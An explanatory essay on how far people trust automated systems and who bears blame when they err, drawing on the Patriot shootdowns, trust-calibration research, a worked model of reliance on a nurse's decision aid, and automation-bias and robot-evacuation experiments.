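# Trust and Blame When Machines Act: Overtrust, Undertrust and the Moral Buffer

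## Machines that act and people who answer for them

Machines now carry out many actions that people once directed step by step, such as steering cars, launching missiles at aircraft and lifting frail people out of their chairs. Other machines recommend an action and leave a person to take it. Engineers and psychologists who study how far people trust such machines find both too much trust and too little. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly studied who should answer for the harm when a machine goes wrong. Both lines of work concern the same person at the same moment, as a simple case shows.

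An operator at an air-defence battery sees that the computer has classed a radar track as an enemy missile. The battery will fire unless she cancels within ten seconds. The engineer Mary Cummings gave that figure in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) for crews of the Patriot, the American system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Ten seconds may be too low for one of those cases, a British Tornado, since the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the crew about a minute. Cummings called the Patriot a "management-by-exception" system, meaning that it acts unless a person objects.

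If the operator wrongly stops the battery from firing, an enemy missile may kill the people she is there to protect, but if she wrongly lets it fire, it kills a friendly crew. Whether she should trust the computer depends on how often it is right about tracks like this one, and on whether she can learn anything in ten seconds that the computer has not already used.

Now suppose she lets it fire and the track turns out to be a friendly aircraft. She was the last person who could have stopped the launch, but she did not write the classification rules, buy the system, set the ten-second limit or choose the automatic mode. Whether she is to blame, and who is if she is not, depends partly on how much of the decision she made and partly on what "responsible" means.

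### Degrees of autonomy

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, that selects or carries out actions without a person directing each step. A decision support system is software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. Examples include programs that advise judges on bail or doctors on treatment.

"Autonomous" means less here than when philosophers apply it to people. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, the philosopher Zoë Porter (2021) separates the positive autonomy of a person, who can set her own goals, from the merely negative autonomy of a machine, which is independence from human control. She divides that independence into three dimensions. Independence from intervention is how much of the task the machine completes without a person stepping in. Independence from oversight is how far it can run unwatched.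 Independence from explicit instruction is low when engineers write out every step from input to output, and higher when they set up a learning procedure and let the machine arrive at its own way of doing the task. A machine can have a lot of one kind and little of another. For example, a car that drives the whole journey under a person's constant watch is highly independent of intervention but hardly independent of oversight.

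Blame depends most on how much control a person has over the machine's action. She may approve each action before it happens, which engineers call being "in the loop", supervise with the power to step in, which they call being "on the loop", or be absent. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on such systems for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Patriot missile system can operate in either of the first two ways. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so an operator who does nothing permits the launch.

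Writers disagree about where autonomy begins. Hawley calls a system autonomous only when people can no longer intervene. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the Pentagon's wider definition, which covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further input once activated, even if an operator can override it. The battery with the ten-second veto is therefore autonomous by the Pentagon's definition but supervised by Hawley's. The wider definition seems more useful for thinking about blame, because it does not rest on the assumption that a person with a veto is able to use it.

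Engineering alone does not settle how autonomous a system is, either. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, and the company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. New orders could remove that step without any change to the drone. American policy would not necessarily prevent this. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that no rule requires a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite one. The Department of Defense requires that the design of such weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has no agreed definition,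 and American diplomats have said it is deliberately vague because the right level varies with the setting. In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive that contains it.

A person may also decide less than her formal role implies. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses press investigations into software that the Israeli military reportedly used to list bombing targets in Gaza. Formally, the software only supported decisions, and a person approved every strike. One anonymous source said that officers spent about twenty seconds on each target, long enough to check that the target was male. The account rests on unnamed sources, but if it is right, these officers were in the loop and still had little more chance to judge than the operator with her ten-second veto.

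### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the attitude that a machine will help one reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is acting on the machine's output, whatever one thinks of it. A machine is trustworthy if it does what its users need under the conditions in which they use it. An operator who doubts the computer but lets it fire because she has no time to check is relying on it without trusting it. She may also completely trust a machine that is not trustworthy. Counting how often operators override a system measures only their reliance, so trust and trustworthiness have to be inferred. Whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machine can do, is a separate question.

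### Five senses of responsibility

"The operator was responsible" can mean at least five things, and people who argue about machines often switch between them. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) sort these meanings in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, drawing on a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

The broadest sense is causal. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. In the air-defence case, one such set contains the aircraft's flight path, the rule that classed the path as a missile's, the automatic mode and the operator's failure to cancel. Without her failure to cancel, the other conditions would not have sufficed, so she is a cause. The classification rule is a cause by the same test. The test does not rank causes, and it applies equally to people, machines and storms.

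Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. It is forward-looking, and one can criticise it before anything has gone wrong. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and free of conflict with her other duties. They consider it unrealistic, for instance, to expect a driver to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. A duty to veto within ten seconds may also be unrealistic if checking a track properly takes longer.

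Cummings uses "accountability" to mean having to explain and justify oneself. This need not involve guilt, since a commander may owe an inquiry a full account of a reasonable decision. The word can confuse readers because Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving resentment, demands for an apology or punishment. That is moral blameworthiness, which requires that the person fell short of a duty or of the care and respect that people owe one another. It also has further conditions, which philosophers count differently.

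Legal liability is exposure to a legal penalty or to a claim for compensation. In common-law countries, crimes generally require both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. Negligence, the usual civil claim, requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the kind of harm the duty was meant to prevent. People and companies can be liable without being to blame. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product without having been careless, and an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong.

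Causing a harm is necessary for being blameworthy, but far from sufficient. Porter and colleagues mention NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause", because readers associate it with blame. They think this worry is overdone, which is reasonable, because an investigator who is not allowed to name causes will find it hard to prevent the next accident.

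### Control and knowledge

Whether someone who caused a harm deserves blame for it depends mainly on two conditions, both of which go back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person could in practice have chosen not to cause the harm. The knowledge condition requires that they were not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

Porter's thesis describes imaginary cases in which each condition is not met. In one, a self-driving car is slow to detect a child because trees cast striped shadows across the road. The car signals its passenger to take over but gives her too little time, so she has no usable control despite having a steering wheel, and the car hits the child. In another, a care home uses a robot to help residents stand up. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower runs outside, and together these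 lead the robot to wrench his shoulders. The developers had worked with physical therapists to make the robot safe, and arguably nobody was negligent in failing to foresee the injury. Such surprises are more likely with machines that learn their own way of doing a task, which is why independence from explicit instruction is relevant to blame.

The operator at the console meets both conditions only in part. She can press a cancel button, but has only ten seconds to find a reason to. She knows what the display shows, but perhaps not how often it is wrong. Her ignorance excuses her less if she should have known better, and the same is true of her lack of control if she gave the control away. Porter bases her own theory on the point about control. She argues that people who decide to delegate a task to a machine remain responsible for what follows, even if they can no longer steer or foresee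 it.

### The chain of parties

Many other people shaped those ten seconds. The designer chose how the software classifies a track and what the screen displays. The manufacturer built and tested the system. The army or health service that bought it decided that it was good enough to buy and what it would be used for. The commander chose the operating mode and the crew. In medicine, the hospital takes the commander's role and the clinician takes the operator's. Porter and colleagues add the regulators and certification bodies that approve a system for use.

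Decisions made long before an accident can matter more than anything that happens at the console. After the Patriot shootdowns, an American general complained of a "lack of vigilance" among operators. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) warned against blaming them too much and traced their shortcomings to choices that software engineers, procedure writers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

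The machine at the end of the chain is responsible in fewer senses than anyone else in it. It can cause harm and have tasks, but it cannot be liable, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, a status that companies and other institutions have. Most philosophers also deny that it can deserve blame. Some point to its lack of consciousness or understanding, while Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. In her thesis, Porter treats this as a fact about present machines that might not hold for future ones. For now, moral responsibility cannot be handed over to a machine, and people who speak of doing so may be trying to escape a duty of their own.

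### Why trust and blame belong together

An operator who defers to a machine looks for less contrary evidence and steps in less often, so she has less knowledge and control than her position allows. Blame for the outcome would rest on that knowledge and control. A careless operator and one who followed her training may both have watched the same track and done nothing, so whether deference excuses an operator or is itself the fault depends on why she deferred.

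Deferring to a machine may also change how responsible a person feels. Cummings cites the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who warned in 1983 that people using an automated system may feel that "the machine is in complete control" and disclaim accountability for errors. She develops that worry with her notion of a moral buffer, an artefact or process that lets people distance themselves morally from their actions. Feeling less accountable does not reduce anyone's duties, but it can make people less careful in carrying them out.

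Expecting blame also changes how far people rely on a machine. Cummings describes a flight-simulation experiment in which participants who had to justify their performance made fewer of the errors typical of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without seeking or heeding contrary evidence. But fear of blame can also make an operator defer to the machine. Amoroso and colleagues argue that someone who overrides the software will take the blame personally if the override goes wrong, while someone who accepts a bad recommendation can still blame the software.

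That excuse may not protect her from blame. Porter and colleagues describe a widespread concern that the nearest human takes the blame for failures that began much further up the chain, and the Patriot case is an example. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not stopped the second of the two engagements. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

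## How much trust is the right amount

Two shootdowns do not by themselves show that the Patriot crews trusted their computer too much. A person with good reason to follow a machine that is right nine times in ten will usually also follow it the one time it is wrong. Calling that trust excessive requires a standard the person could have met before anyone knew the outcome. Engineers and psychologists judge trust by whether it matches what the machine can do, and reliance by the decisions people reach with the machine's help. Someone can do well by one measure and badly by the other.

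### How trust leads to reliance

Much of this research starts from a model that two engineers, Lee and See, proposed in *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as an attitude. In the model, a person forms beliefs about a machine from what she sees and hears of it, and her trust develops from those beliefs. Trust influences whether she intends to use the machine or do the job herself, and she acts on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because she has no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See therefore object to defining trust as a behaviour, since a researcher who does so will mistake the effects of workload or time pressure for trust.

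Reliance on automation also depends on self-confidence. Operators who trust their own skill more than the machine tend to work by hand, and their confidence can be misplaced. Lee and See mention an experiment in which the automation performed exactly as well as the participants, because it copied their performance, but they still had more confidence in themselves.

Trust and distrust also tend to reinforce themselves. Someone who distrusts a machine does not use it, so she sees little that could change her mind. If she trusts it, she watches it less closely, and her trust can keep growing even while the machine makes occasional mistakes. Two operators who start with slightly different opinions may end up far apart, with one running everything automatically and the other by hand.

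Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. For example, a nurse might use a hospital program that warns when a patient is about to deteriorate. She may trust it because it caught the last five cases on her ward (performance), because she knows that it tracks breathing and blood pressure, as she would (process), or because its makers designed it for wards like hers (purpose). Any of these can mislead her. A good record with adults, for instance, is weak evidence of how the program will do with children. New users often know only a system's purpose. In one experiment, operators who had read what the automation was for trusted it highly before they had seen much of it work. Trust based on only one of these grounds tends to be more fragile than trust based on several.

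### Calibration, resolution and specificity

If the program is right about 90 patients in 100, a nurse with calibrated trust expects about 90 right answers in 100. A nurse who expects 99 overtrusts it, and one who expects 60 undertrusts it.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the nurse uses two programs, one right 95% of the time and the other 60%, but she expects the first to be right 80% of the time and the second 75%. Her average expectation is right, but she treats a very good program and a poor one almost alike.

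Specificity is how closely trust follows particular parts of a machine and particular moments. A nurse who trusts the program's heart-rate readings but not its forecasts shows functional specificity. If she also trusts the program less while a sensor is loose, and as much as before once someone has fixed it, she shows temporal specificity. People seem to manage the functional kind fairly well. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Temporal specificity is harder because trust has inertia. A fault has its largest effect on trust immediately, but part of that effect lingers after the machine has recovered.

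Poorly matched trust leads to the two kinds of bad reliance that Parasuraman and Riley named in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automatic navigation system failed. The ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

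False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and they often occur because designers forget how rare the dangerous condition is. An alarm might catch 99% of emergencies and go off wrongly in only 1% of ordinary checks. If one check in a thousand is an emergency, 100,000 checks will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. Staff who begin to ignore the alarm are right that most of its warnings are false, but ignoring it may still be dangerous.

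Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers automate a function and managers install it without properly considering how people will perform alongside it. They say abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. This matters for blame because an operator may rely on automation too much or too little as a result of someone else's decision.

### A nurse, a program and a hundred patients

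Even if the nurse's trust is calibrated, she still has to decide what to do when she and the program disagree. Suppose she must judge whether each patient needs urgent review. On her own she is right for 80% of patients, and the program is right for 90%. Their errors are independent, so the program is just as likely to be wrong about the patients she misjudges as about the others. She makes a judgment, sees the program's advice, and then gives a final answer. Because only two answers are possible, she and the program agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, and in those cases she keeps her first answer.

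| Her first answer | The program's advice | Patients in 100 | When her final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | Always |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | If she switches |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | If she keeps her answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Never |

Let *a* be the chance that she switches when the advice is right and she is wrong, and *b* the chance that she keeps her answer when she is right and the advice is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, call these quantities relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The accuracy of nurse and program together is

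0.72 + 0.18*a* + 0.08*b*.

If she ignores the program, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, and she scores 80%. If she always defers, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, and she scores 90%. With perfect discernment, both are 1 and she scores 98%. She still gets the last two patients wrong because neither she nor the program has the right answer for them.

Suppose that she cannot tell good advice from bad and switches in some fixed share *s* of all disagreements. Then *a* equals *s* and *b* equals 1 − *s*, and the formula reduces to 0.80 + 0.10*s*. If she switches half the time, her accuracy is 85%. The less often she switches, the less accurate she is, because the program is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements. Telling this nurse to think for herself would do harm unless it also helped her see which advice to doubt.

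Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove a similar result for people who see the advice from the start and either follow it or choose the opposite. If they cannot tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice they follow and never exceeds the machine's. With a machine that is right 70% of the time, people who blindly follow 70% of its advice will be right 58% of the time on average.

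For the nurse to beat the program, *b* must be greater than 2.25 × (1 − *a*). If she accepts 80% of correct advice, she must keep more than 45% of her correct answers when the program contradicts them. If she accepts only half of the correct advice, she cannot beat it, even if she never gives up a correct answer.

People in experiments often fall short of this. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a model that was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 62% to 67% of the time on average, depending on how much of the model's reasoning they saw, so they would have done better to follow every recommendation. They overrode the advice about 30% of the time, and two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Participants did best with the fullest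 display because they followed the model more often, not because they judged its advice better. They followed more of its correct advice (77%, up from 68%) but caught fewer of its errors (35%, down from 44%).

Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, choosing the cases so that the advice was right only half the time. With plain advice, *a* was about 0.30 and *b* about 0.72. These add up to 1.02, close to the 1 expected of someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, so the participants seem mostly to have kept their own answers whatever the advice. Highlighting the words that had influenced the program raised the sum only to 1.08. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the plain-advice result differently, taking the value of *b* as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

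Perfect discernment may be too high a standard. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people with the best result anyone could get by combining the information in the human's and the machine's predictions. If the nurse has only her own verdict and the program's, that best result is 90%, and she reaches it by always deferring to the program. To do better, she needs further information, such as how sure she is about this patient or a symptom the program has no data on. Likewise, if the computer is more accurate than the operator with the ten-second veto and she has no further information, overriding it will on average make things worse.

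A nurse who rightly defers every time will still give up a correct answer for 8 patients in every 100. An inquiry into one of those cases will find that she dropped a right answer for a wrong one, which looks like overtrust. But deferring also corrected her mistakes about 18 other patients, so one bad outcome is weak evidence that she trusted too much. Better evidence would be a fact about that patient that she knew or should have checked, and that suggested the advice was wrong.

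### Shared errors and unequal costs

Real errors are often correlated. For example, the nurse and the program may both rely on the same faulty monitor. Suppose they are both wrong about 6 patients in 100 instead of 2, while each is still right as often as before. The formula becomes 0.76 + 0.14*a* + 0.04*b*. The highest possible accuracy falls to 94%, and a nurse who accepts 80% of correct advice must now keep more than 70% of her correct answers when the program contradicts them to be more accurate than the program. If she misjudged every patient the program misjudges, she could catch none of its errors, so her supervision could not improve its accuracy. Blind switching still gives 0.80 + 0.10*s*, however much the errors overlap.

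The advice changes more when one kind of error is worse than the other. Missing a patient who needs urgent review is usually worse than reviewing one who does not. Suppose that half of the patients need review, that errors are again independent, and that the nurse and the program each err equally often on patients who need review and patients who do not. If she orders a review whenever either flags a patient, she misses only 2% of the patients who need one, compared with 10% if she always defers to the program. Needless reviews rise from 10% of the remaining patients to 28%, and overall accuracy drops to 85%. This policy is still better than always deferring if a missed patient is more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless review. If only one patient in ten needs review, a miss has to be about twenty times as bad.

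So scepticism can be right when it is applied to only one kind of answer. This nurse should act on the program's warnings but doubt its reassurances. An air-defence crew faces the same kind of choice, but either error is much worse, and the crew cannot work out from the system's accuracy alone whether to doubt "missile" more readily than "friend".

### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Others infer trust from behaviour. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) cite a list of nine such behaviours, including how often people comply, how long they take to decide, whether they verify the machine's work and how much of a task they delegate. Because a rating of five out of seven is hard to compare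 with a machine's accuracy of 90%, they designed a game in which players choose what share of a sorting task to give a robot that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces. This puts reliance and capability on comparable scales.

Questionnaires and behaviour often disagree. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting words made people accept more correct advice, but their trust ratings hardly changed (4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it). *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment with the opposite result, in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Lee and See cite another experiment, in which people who scored as prone to complacency on a questionnaire detected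 53% of the automation's failures, while the others detected 19%.

We should expect some disagreement if trust is only one influence on reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues add that trust is an attitude to a whole system, built up over time, while reliance is a choice about one recommendation. A display can also make people feel better about their decisions without making those decisions better. In one study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the AI's prediction made them more accurate, but adding an explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy further.

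Measures of behaviour also differ. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed way to score appropriate reliance. Ten used an older method based only on the advice and the final decision, which counts following wrong advice as overreliance and rejecting right advice as underreliance. Another ten used the measures *a* and *b*, which also account for the person's first answer.

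The older and newer measures can give very different results. For example, a nurse who never looks at the program's advice will still match it for 72 of the 90 patients about whom it is right, and differ from it for 8 of the 10 about whom it is wrong. By the older method, she relies appropriately in 80% of both kinds of case, and the two patients whom she and the program both misjudge count as overreliance, even though she did not rely on the program. The newer measures correctly give her 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from cases in which the person and the machine agreed from the start. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) accordingly looks only at disagreements when it measures how often people switch.

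Asking people for an answer before they see the advice has its own drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many people at work see the advice immediately, and that committing to an answer may make them cling to it, so the method can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. But Schemmer and colleagues note that it matters morally whether wrong advice led someone to abandon a correct judgement or whether she would have been wrong anyway. After a real accident there is often no record of what the operator would have decided alone, so investigators have to guess.

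The evidence also comes mostly from people with little at stake. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) found no field studies among the 96 papers they surveyed in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. The formula also applies to nurses and missile crews, but their values of *a* and *b* may differ from those in these experiments.

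### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting machines. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by arguing that people who trust can be betrayed, while people who only rely on something can be disappointed. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Betrayal seems to require someone capable of good or ill will. A machine has neither, so it cannot betray the nurse, and on this view she can only rely on it.

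One reply is that people do treat machines as having intentions. Wischnewski and colleagues accept that "reliance" is the proper word for inanimate objects, but say that users who anthropomorphise a system move from relying on it to trusting it. This is a good reason for psychologists to study that trust, but it does not show that the trust makes sense, since people also get angry with cars that will not start.

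Lee and See offer a better reply. They grant that automation has no intentions of its own, but argue that it embodies those of its designers. Trust in the program would then be partly trust in the people who built it, and they *can* betray the nurse, for instance by hiding a fault they knew about. They are also a sensible target for her resentment. But this reply does not cover every case. The developers of Porter's imaginary care-home robot took reasonable care, and the resident it injured was let down by the machine but not betrayed by anyone.

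Trust can also be defined without using betrayal as the test. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) that to trust something is to stop questioning it, which a climber can do with a rope. This definition fits the engineering research well. The word "reliance" covers both a nurse who follows the program's advice but checks it each time and one who has stopped checking. For predicting mistakes, the difference between them matters more than whether either could be betrayed.

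The dispute matters more for blame, because two people who trust each other can also share responsibility. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. The same automatic controller always took over, but some participants believed it was another operator. Participants who thought others saw them as untrustworthy were more willing to hand control to the supposed operator, but this made no difference when they were handing it to the machine. The experimenters suggested that operators may see themselves as sharing responsibility with a human partner but as solely responsible when the partner is a machine. This explanation is tentative, and it conflicts with Sheridan's worry that operators will feel the machine is in complete control.

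## Too much trust

A nurse who follows bad advice may have had no reason to doubt it, so psychologists test whether people trust machines too much by setting up situations in which the machine is wrong and the person has the means to notice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist told them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, but 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, only 25% made the same mistake.

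### Omission, commission and complacency

Those pilots made an error of commission, which means following a machine's wrong advice despite available information that contradicts it. Automation bias also includes errors of omission, which means failing to act because the machine gave no warning, despite other evidence of a problem. For example, a pilot on autopilot may not notice the aircraft drifting off its altitude because no alarm sounds and he has not compared the altimeter with the flight plan.

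Jovchevski and colleagues argue that someone shows automation bias only if they could have obtained contrary evidence. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. So if the air-defence operator cannot check anything in ten seconds, she does not show automation bias by letting the battery fire, and the people who set the limit are more to blame than she is.

Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine, whether or not anything goes wrong. A complacent operator can go years without an error if the machine works. If it fails silently, she will probably make an error of omission. An error of commission does not require complacency, since someone can look at the contrary evidence and still do as the machine says. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks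 at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not eliminate it. Automation bias does not require competing tasks, since a 2017 review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues also found it in people with a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace.

Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when a person never consults the contrary evidence, and they compare this to negligence. They call it strong when she knows of the evidence but follows the machine anyway, treating it as a better authority than everything else in front of her. Investigators who want to assign blame need to know which of these happened, and they cannot tell from the outcome alone.

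### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to track a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenter warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

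Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with a computer aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time.

Cummings later wrote that 39 of the 40 subjects made errors of commission, and that they "almost always followed" the wrong instructions. The count is nearly right, though the percentages in Skitka's breakdown imply that it should be 38 of the 39 students she analysed with the aid. But "almost always" is wrong. Nearly all the students followed at least one of the six wrong instructions, but only nine followed all six. Another nine followed five, and sixteen followed three or fewer.

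These students relied on the aid too much, even though they do not seem to have overtrusted it. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were right, but on average they put both figures at about 82%. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as results of overtrust, but that cannot be the whole explanation if people make the same errors with a machine they underrate. However, the students gave their estimates at the end, after the aid had failed several times, so they may have trusted it more at the start.

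### Why people follow wrong advice

Skitka and her colleagues attribute overtrust mostly to saving effort. Checking a gauge takes work, and a message from the computer gives people a reason to skip it. The experiment only partly supports this explanation. Students with the aid found the task just as difficult as the others did, reported trying just as hard, and were no better with the joystick. If the aid saved them any effort, they did not notice, or did not put that effort into flying.

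People may also follow a computer because they believe it knows better. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka's group got mixed results on this. In experiments where all the relevant information was easy to see, people who believed computers were superior were much more likely to follow wrong advice, but where the information took more work to find, that belief mattered less than attention and effort. This makes sense if perceived authority mainly produces the strong kind of automation bias and saving effort mainly produces the weak kind.

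Attention also lapses when failures are rare. An operator who has checked a machine a thousand times and always found it right can come to feel that checking is a waste of time. She may keep looking at the instruments without taking in what they show. In one set of simulated flights that Aviation Today describes, pilots received a false message of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire. Afterwards they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so an honest pilot may tell an inquiry that she checked when she did not.

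Finally, people may treat the machine as a teammate. People in groups often make less effort than they would alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing, and feel less responsible for the result. Skitka asked the students with the aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Agreement correlated with errors of commission at 0.66, slightly more than the belief that the aid made them more accurate (0.59). This is the most direct sign in the experiment that deferring to a machine and feeling less answerable go together. However, the question was about responsibility for a task, not for a harm, and students who had followed the aid may have agreed afterwards that they had off-loaded responsibility because that described what they had done.

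In a second experiment in the same report, 144 students flew with the aid, either alone or in pairs with both members responsible for monitoring. On average they followed just over half of the aid's wrong instructions, and the pairs did no better than the people flying alone. Each partner may have left the monitoring to the other, but the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they may have just been busy.

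### A robot in a smoke-filled corridor

Students at a flight simulator risk nothing, but *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tried to make people feel at risk. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which a hidden researcher controlled, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. It took half of them straight there. With the other half, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door the volunteer had come in by. All 26 people followed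 it, including the 13 who had just seen it go into the wrong room.

The researchers then tested what would make people stop following the robot. In one variation, the robot broke down on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had. In another, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room that was blocked by furniture and had no visible exit. Most people in that group did not leave the way they had come in. Across all 42 volunteers, according to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. Since the first 26 all followed, 11 of the 16 in the later variations must have followed too.

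These groups are very small. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, lists six people in the group that received wrong directions, so "most" may mean four. Even the unanimous result could be due to chance. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about one time in eighteen.

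It is also unclear whether the first 26 did anything unreasonable. Smoke filled the corridor they had come through, the robot pointed to a real exit, and an emergency robot might well know where the fire is. The robot had got lost on the way to a meeting, but that is some, not overwhelming, evidence that it was a poor guide. Wagner adds that few volunteers noticed the exit sign. They were watching the robot, so many never compared the sign with the robot's directions. Very few people followed the advice to enter the dark room, which is the better test of overtrust because the advice was obviously bad.

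The volunteers may not have believed in the fire either. According to Wagner's slides, they gave the emergency low scores for realism, and someone who thinks a fire is fake sees no risk in following a robot into a dark room. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports several explanations from the researchers. Perhaps the volunteers knew they were safe, followed the robot out of politeness or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. They were also mostly students, who may trust technology more than other people do.

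But the wish to complete an experiment cannot explain every such case. Wagner describes a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students had recently received a security warning and did not know they were in an experiment. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. Fifteen students later said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, but 13 of them let it in anyway.

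### The opposite result on a screen

The researchers had expected people to abandon the robot, because people in their simulations had done so. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people online to escape from a virtual maze against the clock, with or without a robot guide. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds, while a bad one took 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit. Participants then chose whether to use the robot in a second maze. Reported trust fell by 53% when the robot had done badly, and people who reported less trust were much less likely to choose it again.

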